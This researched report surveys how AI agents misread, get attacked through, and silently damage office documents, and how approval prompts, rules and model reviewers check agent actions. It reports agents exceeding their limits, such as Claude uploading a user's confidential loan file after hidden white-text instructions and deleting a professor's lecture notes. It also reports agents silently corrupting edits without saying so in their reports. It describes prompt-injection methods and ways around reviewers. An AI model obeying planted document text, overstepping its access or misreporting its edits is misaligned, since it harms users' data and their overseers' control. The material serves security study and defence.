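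Extraction tools also drop content that people can see. Li tested ten common ones and found 19 kinds of hidden content that at least one tool passed on and 12 kinds of visible content that at least one left out. Tools that read Word files often skip headers, footers and footnotes, where authors tend to put limits and exceptions. In one of Li's test files, a manual gives the maximum safe pressure of a pump in the footer. A tool that reads only the main text omits this limit, and a reader couldn't tell from the agent's summary that it was missing.

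The active parts pose a different danger because they can act when an office program opens the file, whether a person or an agent started that program. A macro is a small program stored in a document. Some formulas can fetch data from the internet, and an external link can make an office program load a template or picture from someone else's server. These parts normally do nothing while a tool extracts text.

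### Where each risk enters

An agent that handles a document goes through several steps, and each adds its own risk.

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Find the file | The agent picks an old version, another client's file or a file that an attacker put there |
| Convert or render it | A malformed file exploits a flaw in the converter, or an active part runs |
| Extract the text | The tool adds hidden content, drops visible content or changes values and word order |
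| Put the text into the model's input | The model takes planted text for an instruction, or mixes up facts from two clients |
| Write and run a script on the file | The script acts on the planted text with the user's permissions |
| Save the result, which someone opens | Active parts run on the reader's computer, or the reader receives another client's data |

Converters are complicated programs, and an attacker can choose every byte of what they read. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the AI security company PromptArmor gave Claude a plain text file with a name ending in .pdf. After Claude tried to read it once, every later message in the conversation produced an error. PromptArmor suspects that an attacker could use planted instructions to make Claude create such a file and block its own session. A more serious flaw in a converter could let an attacker run code before the model reads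 any of the document.

Active content can also pass through an agent and take effect only when it reaches someone else. Suppose a product name in the supplier's list begins with an equals sign. If the agent's script copies the name into a new workbook, some programming libraries will store it as a formula, and Excel may calculate it when a colleague opens the file. A sandbox around the agent would not protect the colleague, because the formula runs on the colleague's computer.

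Data can pass from one client to another in the same way. An agent that writes a proposal for one client by editing another client's proposal may replace all the visible text but leave the old client's name in a comment, a tracked deletion or the file properties. A chart copied from Excel into PowerPoint can include the entire workbook, so a user who checks every slide could still send one client's prices to another.

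### How often false content reaches the answer

Li tested eight products in October 2026 with five kinds of crafted Office file, running each combination ten times. The files contained false or misleading content but no instructions to the model. One, for example, had a claim of security certification in hidden text, and another had an inflated budget total. In 64 percent of the 400 trials, the attack succeeded, meaning that the product repeated the false content without mentioning any discrepancy.

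| Chat assistant | Misled | Coding agent | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | GitHub Copilot CLI | 86% |
| Claude | 80% | Codex | 82% |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 80% | Claude Code | 24% |
| ChatGPT | 40% | Antigravity | 22% |

The percentages come from repeated runs of a few files, but the differences between products are still informative. Claude Code and Google's Antigravity did better because they unpacked the archive and inspected its parts, while Copilot CLI and Codex relied on the text from a standard extraction. Inspection protected an agent only against problems in the parts it checked. The number format still misled Claude Code in all ten trials, and the missing footer misled Antigravity in all ten.

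A better model can't easily make up for bad extraction. Li gave three current models the extracted text alone and asked simple questions, such as the total due on an invoice. All three gave the false answer every time. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items, but the tool had inflated those too, so they added up to the false total.

*Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using 210 documents based on financial reports. Four companies' APIs repeated planted facts in 48 to 76 percent of 8,400 trials, but never in 840 trials with clean versions of the same documents. Three Claude models of very different ability, which all read Office files through the same skill, were vulnerable to the same 16 of the 21 methods.

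They also found that a routine update can create a weakness. Version 3.8.3 of pandoc, the converter that Claude's skill uses for Word files, ignored text boxes placed off the page, but version 3.10 extracted them. A company that updates its converter to recover more text may also expose its agent to more hidden text.

Liu and Ming found 25 ways to make the text extracted from a PDF differ from what the page shows. Each worked on at least one of 16 PDF tools. Nine worked on Adobe Acrobat, the most consistent of the tools that could both display and extract text, and 22 worked on Pdfium, an open-source PDF engine. The researchers then tested the same 25 tricks on seven commercial AI services. On each service, between 12 and 21 tricks worked in at least one of ten attempts, and most of those worked nearly every time.

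### How often models obey a document

In all three studies, the planted text stated false facts. Hidden instructions can enter by the same route, but the model may still refuse to follow them. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of AI-written compliance documents, reports that instructions embedded in a source document succeeded 57 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for instructions added directly to the prompt.

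A test's result can depend on how the attack is delivered. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) describes instructions written in Unicode characters that don't appear on the screen. They succeeded in 116 of 455 runs (25.5 percent) when the agent received them in files, but never as plain text. A developer who pasted test attacks into the prompt would have concluded that the agent was safe from them.

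Here too, adaptive attacks succeed far more often than fixed ones. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) put instructions in the text of user-supplied documents and counted an attack as successful if the model tried to use the tool the attacker named. Fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 17.9 percent of cases. Automated adaptive attacks raised the worst-case rate to 98.2 percent.

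### Reading pages as images

An agent can avoid many extraction problems by rendering each page as an image and giving it to a model that can read it. The model then sees roughly what a person sees, without speaker notes or hidden sheets, and with the displayed number in each cell. Li observed this benefit in Notion, a document application that lets users choose the model. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used only the extracted text, and the crafted files misled them in every trial. Grok 4.6 also used the rendered pages and resisted every attack.

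Models may also be less likely to obey instructions that appear in an image. Zhang and colleagues gave models the same untrusted content either as text or as a picture of black letters on a white background. They think the models responded differently because developers train models to follow instructions mostly with text examples.

| Model | Attack success as text | Attack success as an image |
|---|---|---|
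| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.4% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 55.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 64.3% |

These figures are for fixed attacks. Against attackers who adapted to the defense, images still helped, but the worst-case success rate for GPT-5.4 mini was 17.8 percent rather than zero. The method also doesn't remove hidden content by itself, because the text it turns into an image may already have been extracted from a hidden layer. To get both benefits, the harness has to render the original page.

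*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) likewise found that the protection depends on the model and the attack. Gemini still followed about half of the instructions in images to add something to an answer or change its format, while the five other models followed fewer than 12 percent. Qwen followed most of the instructions to replace the answer with a fixed phrase, and Gemini followed almost none. The protection may also not last, because when Zhang and colleagues trained a model further on harmless instructions in images, it became more likely to follow instructions in images generally.

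Li estimates that extracting a document's text costs roughly a hundredth as much as rendering the document and having a model read the images. An agent can't see the formulas in a picture of a spreadsheet, so it needs the underlying file to edit the workbook. Zhang and colleagues found that for two of three models, the share of problems solved on a software repair test was 9 to 10 percentage points lower when the models received all tool results as images.

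Some services may change how they read a document without telling the user. Liu and Ming found one web chat service that ignored hidden text in short PDFs but repeated it from longer ones, probably because it switched from reading page images to reading extracted text. A test with a short document would have given the wrong impression of how the service handles a long contract.

### The file upload from Claude Cowork

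In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, PromptArmor showed how a document could make Cowork send out a user's files. In the demonstration, the user connected a folder of confidential real estate documents, uploaded a Word file that appeared to be a skill for analyzing property, and asked Cowork to apply the skill. The file contained instructions in tiny white letters, which Claude received along with the visible text.

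The hidden text contained instructions for Claude to upload the largest file it could find to Anthropic's file storage service, along with the attacker's access key. Claude ran the upload command without asking for approval. The file, a loan estimate with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, ended up in the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it.

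Cowork ran the command inside a virtual machine that, by default, can contact only a specific list of internet domains (Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*). The list had to include Anthropic's domain because Cowork can't work without it. The network filter checked where the request was going but not whose account would receive the file.

PromptArmor carried out this attack on Claude Haiku. In a separate test, the more resistant Opus 4.5 followed instructions in a malicious software guide and uploaded customer records by the same route. Neither demonstration gives a success rate.

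The weakness was older than Cowork. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had described it in 2025 for the claude.ai website, in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, his method could upload several files of up to 30 MB each. Anthropic first classified his report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability, but later accepted that such reports were in scope. It advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. PromptArmor objected to similar advice for Cowork because office workers can hardly be expected to recognize a suspicious command.

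Anthropic has since fixed the problem with a proxy, a program inside the virtual machine that intercepts every request to Anthropic's service. When a Cowork session starts, the virtual machine receives its own temporary token. The proxy lets through only requests that carry this token, so it rejects those with an attacker's key. It also blocks request settings that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The check must happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's.

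Like other limits outside the model, the fix should hold however persuasive the hidden text is, but it covers only Anthropic's service. If a user connects Cowork to another company's file storage, an attacker might be able to open an account there and try the same attack.

### Cleaning and separating documents

A harness can remove hidden and active content before the model reads a file. Li's program, Prism, applies the display rules in the Office standard to work out which text a person would see. It drops white text on a white page, restores footers and converts stored numbers to their displayed form, in about half a millisecond per document. It recovered the visible version of all 28 new test files. But the standard doesn't specify the reading order of text boxes on a slide, so for nearly all presentations Prism has to compare images from two rendering programs, which takes about 12 seconds.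 The fast part of the program also failed to filter out text half a point high.

Removing everything hidden would also remove content that users sometimes want the agent to read, such as a colleague's comments to summarize or speaker notes to turn into a script. Liu and colleagues suggest, but haven't built, a system in which tools keep a label on each piece of text to record where it came from, so that the model wouldn't mistake a line from a hidden sheet for part of the visible table.

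Filters that look for suspicious wording are less reliable, partly because they often run after text extraction has removed the evidence. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested PromptGuard, a model that detects prompt injection, on text extracted from PDFs. It caught 25 percent of the files with hidden instructions. A detector that also used the PDF's structure caught 971 of 973 and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files. However, the files were artificial one-page documents, similar to those the detector had trained on. On one hiding method that it had not trained on, it did slightly worse than chance.

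A harness could also show users the extracted text, or only the places where it differs from the page. For the budget, a user would see $1,000 next to 1,000,000 and could ask which was right. In a test of this kind of comparison, Prism flagged 5 of 193 harmless documents, and some of those 5 did contain text outside the visible area. The comparison is less useful when the person running the agent doesn't know what the document should contain, which is common when a manager approves a file and an assistant processes it.

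Converting a document, like running a build, is safer in a sandbox with no network access, no credentials and no files except that document. The output still needs care, because even an isolated converter will pass instructions planted in the document to the model as ordinary text.

The simplest precaution is to keep strangers' documents away from private ones. If the folder in PromptArmor's demonstration had held only the uploaded file, Claude could have sent the attacker only the attacker's own document. Anthropic advised Cowork users not to grant access to sensitive files, though PromptArmor notes that Anthropic also encouraged them to let Cowork organize their desktops. Many tasks, such as checking a supplier's quote against the company's own price list, need both kinds of file. For these, the user can copy the two files into a new folder, so that an attacker could steal only the price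 list.

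## How agents damage the documents they edit

An agent can also damage a harmless document that it has read correctly. For example, a user might ask it to correct one sales figure in a quarterly workbook. The agent corrects the figure, but it also replaces the formula for the total with a fixed number. The workbook looks fine because the total is currently right, but the total won't update when someone enters new figures next quarter.

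An agent silently corrupts a document when it makes the requested edit but also changes something else, with no error message and no mention of the change in its report. People usually notice a missing folder eventually, but they may copy a wrong total into other documents before anyone checks it. Backups also help less than they do with a missing folder, because each new backup saves the damaged version and the user has to work out which older one was still correct.

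### How one edit changes something else

An agent can edit just the part of a file that needs changing, or it can read the contents and write a new file. The second method is riskier because the new file lacks anything the reading step left out, and the model may alter any passage it copies.

In Excel, a cell with a formula stores both the formula and its last result. Some programming libraries load only one or the other. If a script loads the results and saves the workbook, every formula becomes a fixed value. Harnesses often limit how much output a command can return, so the model may receive only the first few hundred rows of a long sheet. If it rewrites the sheet from those rows, the rest are lost. Saving a workbook as CSV, a plain-text table format, keeps only one sheet and no formulas. When someone opens the CSV file in Excel, part number 00417 may turn into 417.

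In Word, a cross-reference such as "see clause 7.2" is usually a field, which looks up the number of a marked clause. If an agent retypes the sentence, the field becomes ordinary text, and it still reads "clause 7.2" after someone inserts a new clause and the old one becomes 7.3. A script that replaces a whole paragraph can also remove a lawyer's tracked deletion, along with the record of who proposed it. Converting the document to a simpler text format and back removes most of the company's own styles.

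The model can also change the meaning of text it was only supposed to tidy. For example, when asked to improve the grammar of a contract, it might change "the supplier shall deliver by Friday" to "the supplier will aim to deliver by Friday". The new sentence reads well, so a quick proofread won't reveal the problem.

*DocOps* (2026) tested agents on complex document tasks and found cases where they completed an edit but broke formulas, styles, bookmarks or validation rules, which limit what a user can enter in a cell. Over several steps, agents also lost track of details such as hidden sheets and the order of slides. The most common failure was accepting a result that looked right without checking that it worked.

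### What DELEGATE-52 measured

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, Microsoft Research, 2026) measured how much content models preserve over a long series of edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, with documents such as accounting ledgers, recipes, crystal structures and sheet music. All the documents are plain text, so the results don't show how often agents lose Word styles or Excel formulas.

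Scoring an edit normally requires a correct answer to compare it with. The researchers avoided needing one by pairing each instruction with another that reverses it. For example, a model splits the ledger of the nonprofit Hack Club into a separate file for each type of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger. Each test ran ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions, each starting from the result of the last.

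For each domain, a program extracts the content of the final document and compares it with the original. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40 percent of the score, and the tips for 20 percent. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score considerably, but changing it to 0.2 kg has no effect.

After 20 interactions, the 19 models had lost or corrupted half of the content on average. Of the three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 80.9 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1 percent and GPT-5.4 71.5 percent, which means they corrupted an average of 25 percent. That figure is the share of content damaged by the end, not how often an edit went wrong, although IT Brew's *can you block the breach* reports that these models corrupted data "about one-quarter of the time".

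Results varied widely by domain. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved a score of at least 98 percent in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models tended to do better on repetitive, structured documents than on ordinary prose, so a programmer's good experience with an agent is weak evidence that it will handle a contract well.

Better models also made errors that are harder to see. Missing content accounted for 70 to 73 percent of the damage done by the weakest models, but only 22 to 27 percent for the two Claude 4.6 models. The rest of their damage was content that was still there but wrong. A user may notice that a ledger has become shorter, but probably not that one of its amounts has changed.

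### What made the damage worse

Laban and colleagues tested how different conditions affected the losses. The table shows how much content GPT-5.4 preserved. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.

| Condition | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Main test without distractor files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| Main test with tools | 89.2% | 68.3% |
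| Documents of 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Documents of 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

The last two rows come from a separate test of five domains without distractor files, so they can be compared only with each other. Document size had a larger effect as the number of interactions grew. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 percentage points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20.

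Distractor files are related documents that the task doesn't require, such as the nonprofit's reimbursement policy. Removing them made little difference at first but raised the final scores of four models by about 3 to 8 points. This gives users another reason to copy only the necessary files into a working folder.

In longer tests, the losses slowed but did not stop, and GPT-5.4 had preserved less than 60 percent after 100 interactions. In a smaller comparison, the model preserved 87 percent when it repeated one kind of edit ten times, but only 67 percent when the edits varied. A routine monthly update may therefore be safer than a long session of different requests.

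All four models that Laban and colleagues tested with tools did worse than without them, by 6 points on average. Tools can let an agent change one line and leave the rest of the file alone, but the test harness, which the researchers acknowledge was basic, lacked the find-and-replace tool that coding agents usually have. The models could read a file, write a whole file, delete a file or run Python, and GPT-5.4 wrote out the whole file in about half of its edits.

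The result shows that file access and Python are not enough to prevent damage, though Claude Code or Codex may not do as badly. Better editing tools would probably help most with small corrections, and less with the many benchmark tasks that require the model to rework the whole document, such as sorting every expense into a category.

### Why the average is misleading

If the 25 percent loss were spread evenly over the 20 interactions, each would damage about 1.4 percent of the remaining content:

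1 − 0.75^(1/20) ≈ 1.4%

Most of the damage came from a few severe failures rather than a slow buildup that a user might notice. Laban and colleagues call a failure critical if the score falls by at least 10 points in one round trip. For every model, critical failures caused more than 80 percent of the total loss.

About half of the runs with Claude Opus 4.6 had a critical failure. Averaged over all its runs, critical failures cost 26.6 points and smaller drops only 4.3. Because the critical failures occurred in only 49.7 percent of the runs, the affected runs lost far more than the average:

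26.6 ÷ 0.497 ≈ 54 points

Scores sometimes recovered a little afterward, so the final losses were somewhat smaller. Many documents came back nearly intact and others were badly damaged, so the average describes neither group well.

Checking only the first few edits is therefore a poor test of an agent. With GPT-5.4, 14 percent of runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, and 55 percent had one by the tenth. A user who checked only the first result would have caught only about a quarter of the runs that had a critical failure by the tenth round trip.

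The 1.4 percent figure is also a poor guide to small edits, because most interactions in the test involved reorganizing or converting a whole document, which is much harder than correcting a date.

### Microsoft's clarification and newer models

After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft Research published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of how well models preserve content when people do little checking between steps. The benchmark does not measure user satisfaction or task completion, and the researchers do not argue against using AI at work. The note gives a loss of 19 to 34 percent for strong models, which matches the results for the five best models in the paper, and an average loss of less than 1 percent for Python.

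The note does not withdraw any of the results, but it cautions against applying those from the simplified harness to commercial products. Microsoft Research says such products can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialized tools. This is plausible, but Microsoft sells some of these products, and the note contains no measurements of them.

Models have improved quickly on this benchmark. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o preserved 14.7 percent of the content, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, preserved 71.5 percent. Neither the paper nor the note covers models released since then.

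Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists newer models' scores on GDP.xlsx, which tests whether a model can work through a professional workbook and give reliable answers. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 38.3 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 30.3 percent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 22.9 percent. These scores suggest that even the newest models often misunderstand how the parts of a complicated workbook relate, which makes it harder for them to predict what an edit will affect. The scores don't measure silent corruption, because a model can give a wrong answer without changing the workbook.

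### Working on a copy and limiting the edit

Agents can also damage files that the user never asked them to edit. The law professor William Baude lost a syllabus and lecture notes during the page-number task described earlier, though he later restored them from Dropbox. He posted about the case on November 6, 2026, according to IT之家's Chinese report *教授法学教授尝试利用 Anthropic 更新讲义页码，反被 AI 删除全年课堂笔记*.

Claude reported the deletion before Baude had noticed it, so this was not silent corruption. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that Claude's message also mentioned one wrong page citation, 485 instead of 484, that Claude had found but not corrected.

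Tom's Hardware could not determine which model the user was running, and the public accounts don't include the command that deleted the files. The syllabus would probably have survived if Claude had been confined to a folder that held only a copy of the notes.

A working copy protects the original but doesn't reveal errors in the edited version. If the user replaces the original with a damaged copy, the damage becomes permanent unless an older version exists. A copied workbook may also still link to other live files, so the user has to check those links.

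The user can also restrict the edit to named parts, such as one clause or a range of cells. This works best when a program, rather than the model, copies everything else unchanged. In one arrangement that *LEDGER* (2026) used for comparison, the model reads the whole document but changes only the targeted section, so it can use the context without writing out the rest again.

Restricting the kinds of change an editor can make also seems to help. *RLDE* (2026) presents a text editor limited to a fixed set of small changes. Its unnecessary-edit rate was 12.4 percent, compared with 22.1 percent for GPT-4, which is now an old model. It also scored higher for preserving meaning, although GPT-4 scored slightly higher for overall quality.

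Restricting an agent to part of a document doesn't prevent wrong changes within that part. It can also block changes that the document needs. If the agent changes the definition of "delivery date" in clause 2 but can't edit clause 9, which depends on it, the contract may contradict itself.

### Comparing the result with the original

A program can list the sheets, rows, formulas, styles, bookmarks and tracked changes in both versions of a document and report the differences. This would catch a formula that has become a number, or a sheet that has lost its last thousand rows. But counting isn't enough, because a document can have the right number of clauses and still have a wrong word in one. The program also has to parse the document's format. Laban and colleagues had to build separate comparison software for each of their 52 domains.

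*WordInferBench* (2026) tests Claude Code, Codex and Kimi CLI on Word files, with one score for the requested change and another for how well the agent preserves everything else. A company that tests its own agents needs both scores, since an agent can get full marks for the requested change while damaging the rest of the document.

Recalculating a workbook updates outdated stored results and may reveal broken references. It doesn't reveal that an agent has replaced a formula with a fixed number, because there is nothing left to recalculate. To find such a replacement, the user can change an input in a test copy and see whether the total changes. This test will still miss a working formula that calculates the wrong thing, unless someone knows what the answer should be.

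A reviewer who renders the document and looks at each page will catch missing logos, overlapping text and tables that run off the page. The reviewer won't see hidden sheets, and can't tell a formula from a number or a live cross-reference from typed text, because they look the same. *WordEval* (2026) found that tests based on screenshots, visible text or broad measures of task completion can miss failures in Word editing.

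Word's comparison feature can show changed wording, such as "shall" becoming "will aim to". The reviewer still has to recognize that the change matters, which is difficult if the agent has rebuilt the file and the comparison lists hundreds of formatting differences. The comparison also won't show damage that was already in the earlier version, so it is safer to compare with the last version that a person checked carefully.

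Asking another model whether anything important has changed is not a reliable check. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how closely edited documents matched the originals. When the two versions were similar in length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the benchmark's scores. Models used this way tended to give high ratings to documents that looked similar to the originals but contained serious errors.

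A false alarm can also cause new damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies how agents spoil correct work after someone wrongly accuses them of a mistake. If a comparison shows a suspicious figure, the reviewer should check it against the original before telling the agent to correct it.

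## Who approves an action: users, rules or a second model

Comparing an edited file with the original finds damage only after the agent has caused it. A harness can also check an action before it runs by asking the user, applying a list of rules, or sending the action to a second model, known as a model reviewer. Claude Code and Codex can combine all three.

### What users do with approval prompts

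In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness shows the user an approval prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93 percent of these prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97 percent. It sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to them.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are fatigued, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. The model reviewer in Codex approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives, and fatigue can't explain that rate. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for tasks. This is better evidence of whether users pay attention, because even if some of them just want a different design, they evidently read the plans they reject.

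A plan is also easier to judge than a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user less information than a plan or a preview of a file change would.

Zhong and colleagues found that the user's review contributed to the misuse in 105 of their 290 reports of file misuse. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files (some reports fit both descriptions). For example, a prompt to run a project's Python setup script looks routine, but approving it lets all the code in the script run.

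*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that users may repeatedly approve actions because they are tired or need to keep work moving, rather than because they trust the agent more. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often.

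According to Anthropic, 25 percent of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62 percent of users have either used that setting or told the harness to stop asking about a shell command. For these users, an agent's actions often get no review unless a model reviews them.

### Why rule lists allow too much and block too little

Rules let the harness decide without asking the user each time. An allow rule lets a matching command run, a deny rule blocks it, and an ask rule always prompts the user. Codex compares a rule with the beginning of the command, as a user explains in the forum thread *How do you guys work with Codex in auto-approval mode?* If several rules match, the strictest one applies. An allow rule also lets the command run outside the sandbox.

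A rule that allows every Python command checks only the word "python". It doesn't check the code in the rest of the command or in the script the command names, and that code can delete a folder, upload a file or start any other program. The agent can also write the script just before running it, so the user may have approved code that didn't exist when they made the rule.

In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic also reports that 5 percent allow every shell command and another 43 percent allow an interpreter such as Python, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that "a sizable minority" of users allowed all commands beginning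 with "python". They also found a configuration file that always allowed the command that starts a second Codex agent with its checks switched off.

OpenAI advises users to allow precise commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests. This is much safer, although the tests can still run any code in the project.

Lists of forbidden commands block only the forms that someone thought of. A rule against the usual delete command won't match a Python script that deletes the same files. A complete list would have to cover every program that can delete a file, including those the agent hasn't written yet. Anthropic's documentation warns that in Code Mode, Claude can run shell commands in forms that the rules don't match.

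Many sensible rules can't be written as command patterns. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines whether built-in controls could enforce the security rules that people write in CLAUDE.md files. Automatic classification put the enforceable share at 16.6 percent, but human annotators' labels suggested that the true share was well below that. A rule such as "Never commit secrets" depends on what is in the files, which permission patterns don't inspect.

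Rules are predictable. A deny rule in Claude Code applies in every mode, and no model can override it. Deny rules are therefore useful for blocking a few known commands that should never run, such as the one that deploys a company's website.

### Rules written by ordinary users

A harness could ask users for rules about consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, and have a model work out which tools have those consequences. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages.

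Participants in one group had to approve each action themselves. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence.

| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model, referring some actions to the participant | 53.9% | 10.0 |
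| The participant's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The rules did worst because participants seldom used them to decide in advance whether an action could run. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about under those rules. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group.

Even a model reviewer that catches every unrequested action gives limited protection if it only refers the decision back to the user. In the middle row, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved them 46 percent of the time.

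The study has some weaknesses. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group without random assignment, and that group's difference from the model group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the unrequested actions were also mild. In the group that approved everything, 88 percent let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome.

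### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model reviewer takes over most approvals. Suppose an agent has finished an analysis and tries to delete its temporary folder with a command that uses a variable, a placeholder for the folder's path. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, as of November 2026, describes what happens in this case.

The harness first checks the command against the user's rules. Narrow allow rules still apply, but the harness drops broad ones, such as a rule that allows all Python commands.

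If no rule decides the case, the harness checks the type of action. Reading a file or editing one inside the project normally needs no review. Certain protected files are an exception, and so is the agent's first read outside the project, when the harness asks the user. The delete command is a shell command, so it goes to the reviewer.

The reviewer works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only whether to block the action and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run at once. If the filter flags an action, the reviewer evaluates the same information again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Only flagged actions incur the cost and delay of the second stage.

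In March, the reviewer's instructions contained more than twenty rules on what to block, in four broad areas: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing safeguards on shared systems. The list has since grown, and some additions match accidents like those described earlier. It now includes forced deletions of a whole folder through a variable whose value the reviewer can't determine, so the reviewer should block the command in the example. It also includes wildcard deletions in shared temporary folders.

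The harness catches obvious commands to delete the home folder or the whole disk. It won't approve them automatically in any mode and normally doesn't send them to the reviewer, though users who have switched off permission checks can also turn off the prompt for these commands. Like any rule that matches text, this one can miss the same deletion inside a script.

For many dangerous actions, the reviewer also has to decide whether the user agreed. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* distinguishes hard denials, which no request can override, from soft denials, which a specific request can. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a forced push, but "clean up the repo" is too general to do so. The reviewer also blocks actions that the user has ruled out during the conversation. These restrictions, like other early instructions, can be lost when the harness condenses the conversation.

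### What the reviewer does not receive

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the contents of CLAUDE.md and most of the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what the reviewer sees so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. An agent might wrongly claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that the target definitely belonged to the agent. Removing tool results keeps instructions planted in a file or web page away from the reviewer. A separate check scans those results for suspicious text and warns the agent, but doesn't approve or block actions.

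This design withholds some useful information from the reviewer. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent got the job's number from a real list or made it up. Anthropic tried adding the missing text, but the reviewer did worse on overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and includes the agent's own framing. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages, and this version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

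The reviewer is supposed to judge what a command really does. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer can examine the script because its text was part of an earlier tool call. A script that came with the project is harder to judge because its contents reach the agent only as a tool result.

### What follows a refusal

When the reviewer blocks an action, the harness sends the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. In the example, the agent can retry the deletion with the folder's full path written out, so the reviewer can see what the command would delete.

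When a user denies an agent permission, a safer way to do the task sometimes differs only slightly from a way to get around the denial. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents look for alternatives after a denial, which is useful if the user objected to one method but feels like overreach if the user objected to the goal.

Repeated attempts also give the reviewer more chances to make a mistake. If it missed 17 percent of dangerous actions, and an agent tried three versions of the same one, the chance that at least one got through would be about 43 percent if the verdicts were independent:

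1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

Real verdicts on similar commands are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but the calculation shows why a harness needs to limit retries. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. When Claude Code runs without a user, nobody can approve them. In March, such a run ended when it reached the limit, but according to the November documentation, Claude keeps working without running the blocked action.

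The reviewer also checks helper agents. It examines the task before a helper starts, because the helper would otherwise treat the main agent's instructions as if they came from the user. It reviews the helper's actions as they happen and again when the helper finishes. If it finds a problem in this final review, the main agent still receives the helper's report, but with a warning.

### How Auto-review in Codex differs

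Codex normally runs in a sandbox that lets the agent edit the workspace and run commands there but blocks the network. The agent needs approval for actions outside those limits, including network access, edits outside the workspace and some calls to outside tools. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends these approval requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

Anything the sandbox already permits runs without review. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

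- 9,280 ran inside the sandbox.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713.
- The reviewer denied 7. The agent found a safer alternative in 4 of these cases, and in the other 3 it stopped and asked the user.

The user therefore had to answer 3 questions instead of 720. But the reviewer did not review the 9,280 other actions. An agent can delete a morning's uncommitted work inside the workspace without asking to cross a boundary, so Auto-review doesn't consider the deletion.

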